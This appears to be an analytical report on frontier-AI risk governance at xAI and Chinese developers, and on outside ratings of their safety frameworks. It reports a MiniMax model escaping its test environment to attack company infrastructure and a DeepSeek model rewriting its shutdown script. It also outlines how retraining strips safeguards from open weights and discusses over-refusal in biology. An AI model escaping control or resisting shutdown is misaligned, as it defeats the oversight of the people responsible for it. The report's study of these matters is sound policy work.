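According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Kim says in the complaint that he became an important internal voice for safety while working on Grok and repeatedly criticised the company for failing to prioritise safety. He was especially worried that Grok could incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers argue that he was right, because Grok later produced hateful posts and compared itself to Hitler. They present him as a whistleblower who believed that xAI might be breaking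 laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives, among others.

Neither company had commented when that report appeared. The allegations remain unproven. The public episode with Grok supports Kim's concern about hateful output but doesn't show why he lost his job. If the case gets as far as an exchange of evidence, xAI may have to produce emails, test results and sworn accounts from managers, which could make the case one of the best sources on how the company handled dissent. Kim lost his job before SB 53's protections for safety staff took effect, so he may have to rely on older employment law.

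### Grok 4 and the coding model

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) drew attention to the omission eight days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, the same as the new framework. Customers had therefore been using what xAI called its latest reasoning model for six weeks.

The release may not have broken the framework then in force, because the February draft covered only models that were not yet in development. Grok 4 began training in about September 2024, according to a data disclosure attached to the December framework, so the draft probably never applied to it or to any other major Grok model released before August. That defence doesn't help xAI much, because it also means the company's first framework governed none of its important launches for half a year. The Seoul commitments had no similar exception for models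 already in training.

Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for customers of its cloud service, describes xAI's model as "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated and offered through the same service. It warns of a higher risk of harmful content and reports lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. These results concern ordinary safety behaviour more than the ability to cause catastrophic harm, but they cast doubt on safeguards that xAI relies on for both.

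Critics reported that, within days of the August framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, even though its dishonesty rate on MASK was above the framework's limit of one in two. The limit applied to "system deployment" and contained no exception for coding models. xAI could argue that a coding model has fewer occasions to lie to people, and it could cite the clause about benefits outweighing the risk on one benchmark. Either that clause excused the release, in which case the limit did little to restrict what xAI could launch, or xAI broke one of its only two limits.

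In an earlier incident, Grok repeatedly brought up South African racial politics, which xAI blamed on "an unauthorised modification" to its instructions, as Edser recalled in PC Gamer. xAI lists such instructions among its safeguards against catastrophic misuse. If one person could change them without approval, a model could pass its safety tests and then lose some of the protection the testers had relied on.

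### The Grok image scandal

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok on X, Musk's social network, to make sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million such images in ten days, including about 23,000 that depicted children, according to a Virginia court filing summarised in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026). Virginia and Oregon are suing SpaceX, alleging that it knowingly failed to block the images while publicly promoting its protections.

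New Mexico has sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that the company ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Kim made a similar allegation, although his concerns were about discrimination and weapons.

Image abuse falls outside the catastrophic risks the framework mainly addresses, so the scandal was not a clear breach of it. It is still relevant because the framework depends on the same company noticing a warning, deciding that it is serious and restricting a popular product. If New Mexico proves that managers ignored staff warnings about illegal images, it will be harder to believe that they would listen to a risk owner worried about a less visible danger.

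### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.7

xAI's 2026 model cards are more detailed than its framework. In April, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks, nearly three months before the framework added manipulation as a risk area.

Grok 4.5 is an example of a recurring problem with timing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company launched the model on 8 July, and Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reported that it came without a model card. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website*, an independent log of changes to the company's site, shows that the company added the card to the list on its safety page on 15 July. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report no later than deployment. The company may have put the card online earlier without linking to it from the safety page, but customers checking that page would not have found it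 until a week after launch.

On 16 July the company changed the date on its Grok 4.5 announcement to that day, according to the same log. The new date makes it look as if the card came before the announcement. The change might mark a wider release, but the log includes no reason for it.

There are at least two versions of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, and the later one is about five pages longer. Both include a test called "MASK-Rectified". The name suggests a corrected version of MASK, so its scores may not be comparable with the old MASK limit. The company had dropped that limit from the framework eight days before launch.

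Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is about 40 pages long and describes improvements in tasks that assist AI research. Microsoft and Amazon have a threshold for automating such research, but xAI's framework does not treat it as a separate risk. The framework's December version suggested measuring how much of the company's code its own models wrote, but the June version leaves this out.

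The most informative safety result for Grok 4.6 comes from LatchBio, an outside organisation. LatchBio tested models on a set of harmless tasks and 46 dangerous biology tasks disguised as routine research, with the hazard hidden in data or mislabelled files. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the harmless ones, making it the only model above 50% on both measures.

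Grok did well compared with its rivals, but it still failed to refuse about two in five of the disguised tasks, which is worrying. The old limit allowed a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, though on a different test. The gap suggests that a model can reliably refuse obvious requests and still fail to refuse many that a careful attacker would write.

In the same post, the company calls the danger of refusing legitimate biological work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Giving the two equal weight is a major judgement about acceptable risk, even though excessive refusals can obstruct doctors and researchers. Readers can't tell who made that judgement or whether a biosecurity specialist agreed.

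SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September with a new base model and additional safeguards. The company reported record results on LatchBio's tests and on HackerBench, which measures how well models block malicious cybersecurity requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). These tests measure refusal, so they do not show how dangerous the model would be if someone got around its safeguards. The latest model card appears to be the one for Grok 4.6.

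xAI had now released three flagship models in eleven weeks. Under its framework, the company commits to a full assessment only once a year, but it must run evaluations before every public release. Someone therefore had to decide how much of the work on Grok 4.5 and 4.6 still applied to a model with a new base, and the framework does not specify who made that decision.

### Safety hiring and SpaceX's disclosures

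xAI's *Trust & Safety* page says that the company actively hires safety researchers. It doesn't name a team or a head, or give the number of researchers.

Tech Dev Notes recorded several relevant job advertisements in the summer of 2026. In late July the company added "AI Governance" to the title of a security post in governance, risk and compliance, whose holder might help administer the framework. In August it advertised for a threat intelligence analyst, an analyst to respond to law enforcement, and a lawyer for safety, content and law enforcement in Asia. These jobs seem closer to policing the use of Grok and X than to testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Tech Dev Notes often recorded only that the careers page had changed, so the company may also have advertised for model testers.

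As a listed company, SpaceX now has to describe its main risks to investors. According to Edser, SpaceX identified Grok's "spicy" mode, which permits more provocative output, as a business risk in its offering documents. The admission is useful because SpaceX had chosen to offer the mode, but it concerns legal and commercial damage, and investors can't learn from it who has the power to turn the mode off.

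## Who assesses frontier risk at Chinese developers

DeepSeek published a frontier safety framework for its own models on 3 December 2026, and appears to be the only one of China's eight best-known AI developers to have done so. An internal ethics committee must now approve the release of its most capable models' weights. The other seven developers, Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, do not seem to have an equivalent document. But four of them restricted or staged a major release in the second half of 2026, mostly citing hacking risks, so someone at those companies must be assessing risk.

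### One framework among eight developers

Zhipu promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI, a smaller Beijing developer, signed later. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* appeared in 2025. Twelve developers worldwide had published frameworks by December of that year, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and none of them was Chinese.

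| Developer | Framework of its own | Who does the work, as far as outsiders can tell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Policy summary, December 2026 | An ethics committee whose members are unnamed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None known, though it co-wrote general guidance in November 2026 | Three employees helped write the guidance, but their role in testing is unclear |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | None known | Unknown |
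| Moonshot (Kimi) | None known | Unknown |
| MiniMax | None known | Unknown |
| ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu | None known | Unknown |

Zhipu is the hardest to classify. With Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, it produced a guide for developers who let anyone download their models. The guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), sets out how such developers should test a model and decide whether to release it. But the guide contains no promise by Zhipu to apply these steps to GLM, its own family of models, so it is not a company framework like Meta's or Microsoft's.

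The guide credits three Zhipu employees, Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang. They are the only staff at any of the eight developers known to be named in a public document on frontier risk management. The guide doesn't give their job titles, and helping to write about risk assessment doesn't mean they have the power to delay a launch.

### DeepSeek's ethics committee

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company calls the policy an internal framework, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reported, so a fuller version presumably exists. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

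Testers look at what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The tests of what a model tends to do are meant to distinguish models that can deceive people from those that are also inclined to. DeepSeek approves online access and the release of weights separately, so a model that is safe enough to offer on its website may still be too dangerous to release as weights.

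DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers for weight release. It sets the tier separately for each area of risk by comparing the model with those already on the market. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives the main rules.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek needs before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
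| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies keep behind controlled access | Further analysis against "red lines", safeguards and the committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | The committee's approval and a written internal record showing a sufficient margin between the residual risk and the red lines |

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. The red lines draw on a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

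A weakness of the tiers is that a model can move down without changing. Suppose Heron, the invented model, answers 50% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. The best open-weight model answers 45% and the best closed one 60%, so Heron is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. A week before the committee meets, a rival releases weights for a model that scores 55%. Heron drops to L1, and its developer can release it without the committee's approval.

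Microsoft's assessors may also argue that Heron would add little to what people can already download, whereas Meta ruled out that argument. If every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to approve. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases that each look acceptable.

The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. Such a group may be harder to sway than a single head of product. Still, the model and product teams have seats, and the committee both implements and oversees the policy. This merges the first and second lines of defence, as at Meta.

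Press accounts of the policy do not identify who runs the tests or assigns the tier, and they mention no independent audit. It is also unclear whether Liang Wenfeng, who founded and controls DeepSeek, sits on the committee or could overrule it. Every model that DeepSeek intends to release as open weights must be tested in all four risk areas without the filters that protect the online service, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). This requirement addresses the fault in Amazon's tests of Nova Premier, which content filters interrupted. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly enforce such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek has not yet had time to build a record of doing so.

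The form of DeepSeek's committee may be based partly on an older rule. Since December 2023, China's trial measures on science and technology ethics reviews have required organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee of at least seven people. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and a very similar name. Other developers may have committees under the same rule, which could be considering frontier risks without outsiders knowing.

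### Four restricted releases

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Zhipu then widened access and offered the model through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

In October, Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it planned to release as open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with strict cybersecurity safeguards, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). Alibaba also withheld the model's weights, although it had released those of its earlier flagship models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Withholding the weights protects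 the public, but it also protects Alibaba's revenue, because customers must pay the company or a partner to run the model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of a risk assessment than Zhipu's staged release.

MiniMax disclosed that, in tests and training, its M4 model broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. The model also combined software flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax strengthened its systems. It restricted some abilities in the public version but will offer them separately to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions.

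Someone at each company had to decide which version to release, when, and to which users, and someone at MiniMax also had to recognise that the results were serious. The accounts of these releases do not name those people, and they mainly concern cybersecurity, for which companies already employ specialists. An existing security team could run much of this testing, but it would need help to judge whether Kimi or M4 could guide a novice through growing a pathogen.

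### How open weights change the work

As with Amazon's Ergo, once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them or cut off someone who misuses them. The final release decision therefore matters more, and staff have to do more of the work before it.

If Heron is downloadable, testers need to know what a capable attacker could turn it into. If it were an online service, they could measure how often it refuses dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues recommend simulating the attack by retraining the model on harmful material, editing its weights or merging it with other models. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples can remove safety training, and attackers can prompt the model to write those examples itself. In one line of research, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove.

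Most users could not strip a model's safeguards themselves, but one skilled team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else. To find out what such a team could achieve, the testers need full access to the model, enough computing power to retrain it and experts who can judge the retrained model's output.

A committee that first sees a model just before its release is too late to ask for dangerous material to be filtered out of the training data. Filtering is among the most durable defences available, because the model never learns what the attacker wants to recover. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models repaired after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, an attacker can still give the model the missing information in a prompt.

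This affects how much credit Moonshot and MiniMax deserve for restricting their models. The restrictions could last if the companies kept material that teaches dangerous abilities out of the training data, but if they trained the finished models to refuse, a competent attacker might undo that soon after release. DeepSeek's option of removing a dangerous ability from a model has the same problem.

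Tse and colleagues also want open-weight developers to set lower capability thresholds. They consider the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after tampering, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so the result depends heavily on the assessor. Two careful assessors could disagree, for example, about whether hospitals are ready for a new wave of cyberattacks.

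Their guide sorts models into three zones. A green model can go straight to open release if it would remain acceptable after malicious changes. A yellow model needs restricted access or a staged release like that of GLM-5.3. Developers should suspend the release of a red model. If they discover the danger only after release, they have to rely on others, such as the platforms that host the files, to limit the harm.

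The guide leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. But in a test that Concordia AI published the same month, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. A downloaded copy runs without those filters, which suggests that open release does increase the risk. The model may behave differently in ordinary use than in a staged test, but the gap between the two rates is large enough to justify adding loss of control to the guide.

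Staff continue to assess risk after a model is released, but with poorer information. They can watch for abuse of their own online service and guess that people are doing similar things with downloaded copies. They can also look for altered versions on sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. They can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. It is still unsettled who is responsible when someone else modifies a model and causes harm.

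Open release also has a safety advantage, because independent researchers can study the weights directly, check the developer's claims and find faults that its staff missed. More people can then assess the model, but most of them can start only after it is too late to withdraw the weights.

### What the companies disclose

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models that the eight Chinese companies discussed here and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of the 31, the results were available by launch.

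SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. That figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because developers such as Alibaba release many small versions of the same model, and few of these need an assessment for catastrophic risk. Counting only flagship models would be fairer, but on any reasonable count, very few safety results are available by launch. The companies have room to publish them, since they already release long technical reports on how well the same models write code and solve mathematics problems.

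DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, published in Nature in September 2025, is one of the fuller disclosures. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and as better when the company's risk control system was running. It acknowledged that stronger reasoning could make a jailbroken model's answers more practical to carry out, and that retraining could weaken the safeguards. DeepSeek released the weights without the control system, so the moderate rating is more relevant to people who downloaded R1. The safety tests mostly covered harmful answers and jailbreaks, and the paper includes no study of how much R1 would help someone make a biological weapon.

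Chinese developers may assess frontier risks without publishing the results. DeepSeek quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, according to unnamed sources in a South China Morning Post report that DIGITIMES summarised. Its scope and date are unknown. Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese firms are discreet because Beijing is vigilant about AI risks and the firms don't want to damage market confidence. American companies have more reason to publish because risk reports can help them raise money. These incentives could explain why a company would test a model and keep the results private, but a company that had run no tests could also cite them.

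Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The exchange's corporate governance code makes their boards responsible for risk management and for reviewing it at least once a year. A board could meet this duty by looking only at finances, privacy and supply problems. The code does not require it to appoint anyone to assess whether a model could help with a biological attack.

### Pledges, standards and registration

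Chinese companies also work within several arrangements set up by other bodies. These cover different risks, and only two call for a company to assign people to the work.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Catastrophic risks | Must a company assign anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Frontier risks in general | Signatories promise to set up a safety team or similar structure, but face no penalty if they don't |
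| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation and loss of control | No, though it recommends committees and lines of accountability |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, a national standards committee | Weapons knowledge and loss of control, among many other risks | No |
| Registration of public AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | Very few, since it is mainly about content | Yes, a person responsible for the safety of the algorithm |

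DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed the industry alliance's commitments in December 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The first commitment, to set up a safety team or organisational structure, is more direct than the Seoul promise of "sufficient resources". But signatories do not have to publish the team's size, name its head or let it stop a launch. DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. It may have objected to something in the new text or not taken part. Its 2026 policy suggests that it was not absent for lack of interest in the subject.

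The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, is behind the alliance. It runs safety tests and uses the alliance to recruit companies for them. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The tests mainly covered the security of the code the models wrote. CAICT rated nine models as medium risk, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It anonymised most of its results, so a customer could not always tell which company had the problem.

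The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is closest in content to those of Western developers. The two organisations published it in July 2025 and issued version 2.0 a year later. It sets yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and red lines, which mark outcomes that a developer should not accept. It also calls for risk committees and review boards. The whole framework is advisory, so a company can cite the red lines, as DeepSeek does, without giving the laboratory any say over its releases.

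The laboratory tests models against the framework. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), found that none of the recent frontier models it tested had crossed a red line. Most had reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biology and chemistry. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), added 17 harder scenarios to a test of autonomous cyberattacks. It also added a system in which models attack and repair software.

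Both reports describe a collaboration across the laboratory's departments. The first acknowledges four contributors by name, and the second acknowledges eight. Outsiders therefore know more about who tests Chinese models at this laboratory than at most of the companies that build them. Researchers at a second centre of this kind, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, produced a benchmark of frontier risks, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

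TC260 sets national cybersecurity standards, and its AI Safety Governance Framework is official guidance without penalties. The second version, from 2025, said more about catastrophic risks and open-source models than the first, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). In version 3.0, dated 14 September 2026, TC260 warns that AI development may show a self-accelerating trend (*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke, 2026). TC260 also wants open-source developers to tell users about the dangers and forbid certain uses, which a developer could do in its licence without hiring testers.

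Registration is the only one of the four with legal force. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a safety assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The company must give the regulator the name of a person responsible for algorithm safety, but the public usually cannot find out who that person is.

That officer's main job is to keep the service within Chinese content rules. The technical requirements that TC260 issued in 2024 list 31 kinds of unsafe content, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright, and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They include an instruction to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons, but no tests for these dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT found foreign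 evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

The law also has a gap for open weights. The 2023 rules do not apply to an organisation that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without registering it. Most of the eight run public chatbots and must register those services, but a review of how a chatbot answers political questions is little help in judging what someone could do with its weights.

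New standards could close some of these gaps. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a national group on AI safety standards, and his deputies come from CAICT and three other state bodies. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's priorities for the year included the safety of AI agents and a method for assessing the maturity of an organisation's AI security. The maturity assessment could matter more for staffing, because such assessments commonly examine an organisation's people and procedures as well as its products.

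Companies help write these rules. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft a generative AI safety standard that CSET translated, so each has employees who know the subject well enough to negotiate over it. Other official work has focused on more everyday problems, such as a state-led benchmark begun in July 2026 that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In November the government's economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. If these standards require companies to assess catastrophic risk before release, companies will have to assign someone to do it, but the government has not yet announced such a requirement.

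### Whether the work is missing or hidden

A sceptic would conclude that most of the eight developers do little to assess frontier risk. Seven have no known framework, though two of them promised one. Hardly any publish safety results by the time they launch a model, and the tests the law requires focus on content. Companies with good results also have some reason to publish them, since foreign customers worry about Chinese models. On this view, the restricted releases of late 2026 responded to the obvious danger of hacking, and nobody was systematically checking for less obvious dangers.

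Alternatively, the work may go on under different names. A Chinese company may assign it to an ethics committee, an algorithm safety officer or a security department, and report the results to officials instead of the public. MiniMax must have run serious tests to discover what M4 could do. Zhipu had an evaluation process that could delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights, months before its staff helped write a guide recommending such a process. Outside laboratories supply expertise in biology that a young company might struggle to hire.

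The second account is convincing for cybersecurity at MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, where the companies changed their releases. It is much weaker for biological weapons and loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI can test for these risks, but they cannot order a company to delay a release. When they test weights that anyone can already download, their findings come too late to affect the release. For ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, there is too little public evidence to choose between the two accounts.

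## How outside assessors have graded and tested these developers

Outside assessors have mostly graded developers' published documents. Their ratings show which companies describe their decision-making well, but little about how many people do the work or how much authority those people have. Testers with access to a company's models or offices can learn more. Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US government test their models before release, and Meta and Microsoft have accepted a newer voluntary review. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, no developer covered here appears to have outside evaluators working inside the company.

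### The main ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. In July the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected public documents, benchmark results, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

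The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models on a public leaderboard, and it did not grade Microsoft or Amazon. Its index gives little weight to who runs a framework, which falls under "risk governance", one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain. If reviewers weighed the four equally, risk governance would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade. The separate governance domain covers company structure and whistleblowing.

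*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines fewer documents in more detail. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% to 100%, with 25% for sparse, partial treatment of a criterion and 75% for substantial treatment with minor gaps. Firm commitments score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Governance makes up a quarter of the total score. One researcher scored the frameworks and two others checked the results. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them.

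METR compared the same twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 but did not score them. It recorded which of nine elements each framework contains, such as capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and some form of accountability. The last column of the table shows how many of these elements METR found in each framework.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, overall (out of 4.3) | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | METR, elements present |
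|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% | 49% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% | 35% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% | 12% | 9 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% | 15% | 9 |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 25% | 9 |
| Amazon | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 21% | 8 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% | 16% | 6 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | No framework | No framework | No framework |
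| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No framework | No framework | No framework |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No framework | No framework | No framework |

METR found the accountability element in all twelve frameworks, so its list does not distinguish xAI's unnamed risk owners from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive with stated duties. SaferAI's scores separate the companies better. Microsoft scored highest on governance among the four American developers covered here. It got 75% for assigning risks to senior executives and 50% for internal audit, on which no company scored higher, but only 10% for external audit. Amazon got 50% for its rule on reporting a crossed threshold. Meta, Amazon and xAI scored zero for having an executive risk officer, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

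Some of these results are out of date. SaferAI's paper predates version 2 of Meta's framework, so the 15% for governance doesn't reflect the two officers Meta named in April 2026. SaferAI has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute used Meta's new text but judged xAI on its August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced in December. DeepSeek received its F five months before it published a framework.

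The ratings are also not fully independent of each other. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers decide the grades. If both rate a company's governance poorly, they may be responding to the same gap in its written framework.

Percentages from different graders are hard to compare. In an older scoring of company safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university research centre, gave Amazon 58% and Anthropic 82%. SaferAI gave them 18% and 34%. Both scored Anthropic higher, but each percentage only measures how much of that grader's checklist a company's text covers. The Leverhulme Centre took points off Amazon for lacking, among other things, a commitment to outside audits.

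### What companies said about their safety teams

The Future of Life Institute also sent companies a 35-question survey in April 2026, which asked about their staff. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu replied. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began, and neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or the French developer Mistral. Answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company that does not reply loses marks as well as the chance to correct the record.

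In one question, the assessors asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and estimate the number of full-time technical staff. Only Zhipu gave a number. It reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters. This is more than outsiders know about most Chinese developers, but the answer doesn't indicate that any of them can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

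Meta named its preparedness and security teams but not their sizes, and linked to the Muse Spark report, which had already credited them. OpenAI and Anthropic also listed several teams without giving their sizes, and the published answers include none from Google DeepMind. Because even companies with well-known units did not disclose team sizes, Meta's omission is not a sign that its team is unusually small.

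Meta also described its framework as "substantially implemented". The form asked companies that chose this answer to say what was unfinished and when they expected to finish it, but Meta's published answer says neither. The unfinished work may include the protocol for reporting breaches of the framework, which Meta was still developing in April.

Reviewers relied on public evidence for the companies that did not answer the survey. They credited Alibaba with two layers of safety work, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and one in the company's security team. They found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. That finding fits former employees' accounts, but reviewers had no survey answer from xAI to compare it with.

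### How Meta got a C-minus

Meta's C-minus for safety frameworks is a useful test of how much a grade depends on published text. For each indicator, the institute gave reviewers a sheet of evidence with a column for every company. The risk governance sheet has rows for topics such as decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight and culture.

| Row | Evidence about Meta | Where it came from |
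|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can demand more tests or approve a model, and deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval | Framework |
| Advice and challenge | The Director is to have sufficient resources, and an internal governance function reviews risk practices | Framework |
| Audit | The framework describes no internal or external audit | Absence from the framework |
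| Oversight | The board oversees product and regulatory compliance, with no stated power over deployment | Framework |
| Culture | Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Meta has two safety teams | Framework and survey answer |

Meta's own survey answer is the only evidence in these five rows that comes from outside the framework. The rows don't show whether the Director has enough staff, whether the governance function has ever objected to a decision or whether the board has discussed a high risk rating. The first four rows would read the same if Meta had created the Director's post but never filled it. The audit row could instead understate Meta's oversight, because auditors may examine this work without being mentioned in the framework.

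Reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but criticised the company for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving its board no power over deployment. Readers cannot work out how much the governance evidence affected the C-minus, because each reviewer chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Meta's other grades depend more on its conduct. It got a D+ for risk assessment, where reviewers considered the tests it had run on its current models rather than its promises. It also got a D+ for governance and accountability. Reviewers thought reasonably well of its whistleblowing policy but gave more weight to its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other cases of suppressing dissent.

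### Whether scores reward paperwork

Critics can fairly object that a company can raise its score by writing a better document. For example, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review its response to a dangerous model. When the next version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", SaferAI lowered the company's score for advice and challenge, though the councils may have continued to meet as before. Google DeepMind ended up with 12% for governance, below Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft, even though its safety teams are better known than theirs.

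SaferAI's closest criterion to a preparedness unit requires a central function that coordinates all AI risk management. OpenAI scored zero on it, despite having a team called Preparedness. The score could be correct on SaferAI's definition, since that team may not coordinate every risk process, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lacks staff for this work.

Grading a company on its documents can also make it look better than it is. xAI scored 75% for a culture in which employees can speak up, because its August 2025 framework promised to protect people who reported breaches. If Devin Kim's allegations are true, xAI broke that promise the following month.

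SaferAI accepts much of this objection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that its method may underrate companies that do good work but write little about it, and overrate those that make detailed promises but ignore them. Its criteria also check whether a process exists on paper, not whether it works, so a company could earn full marks for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything.

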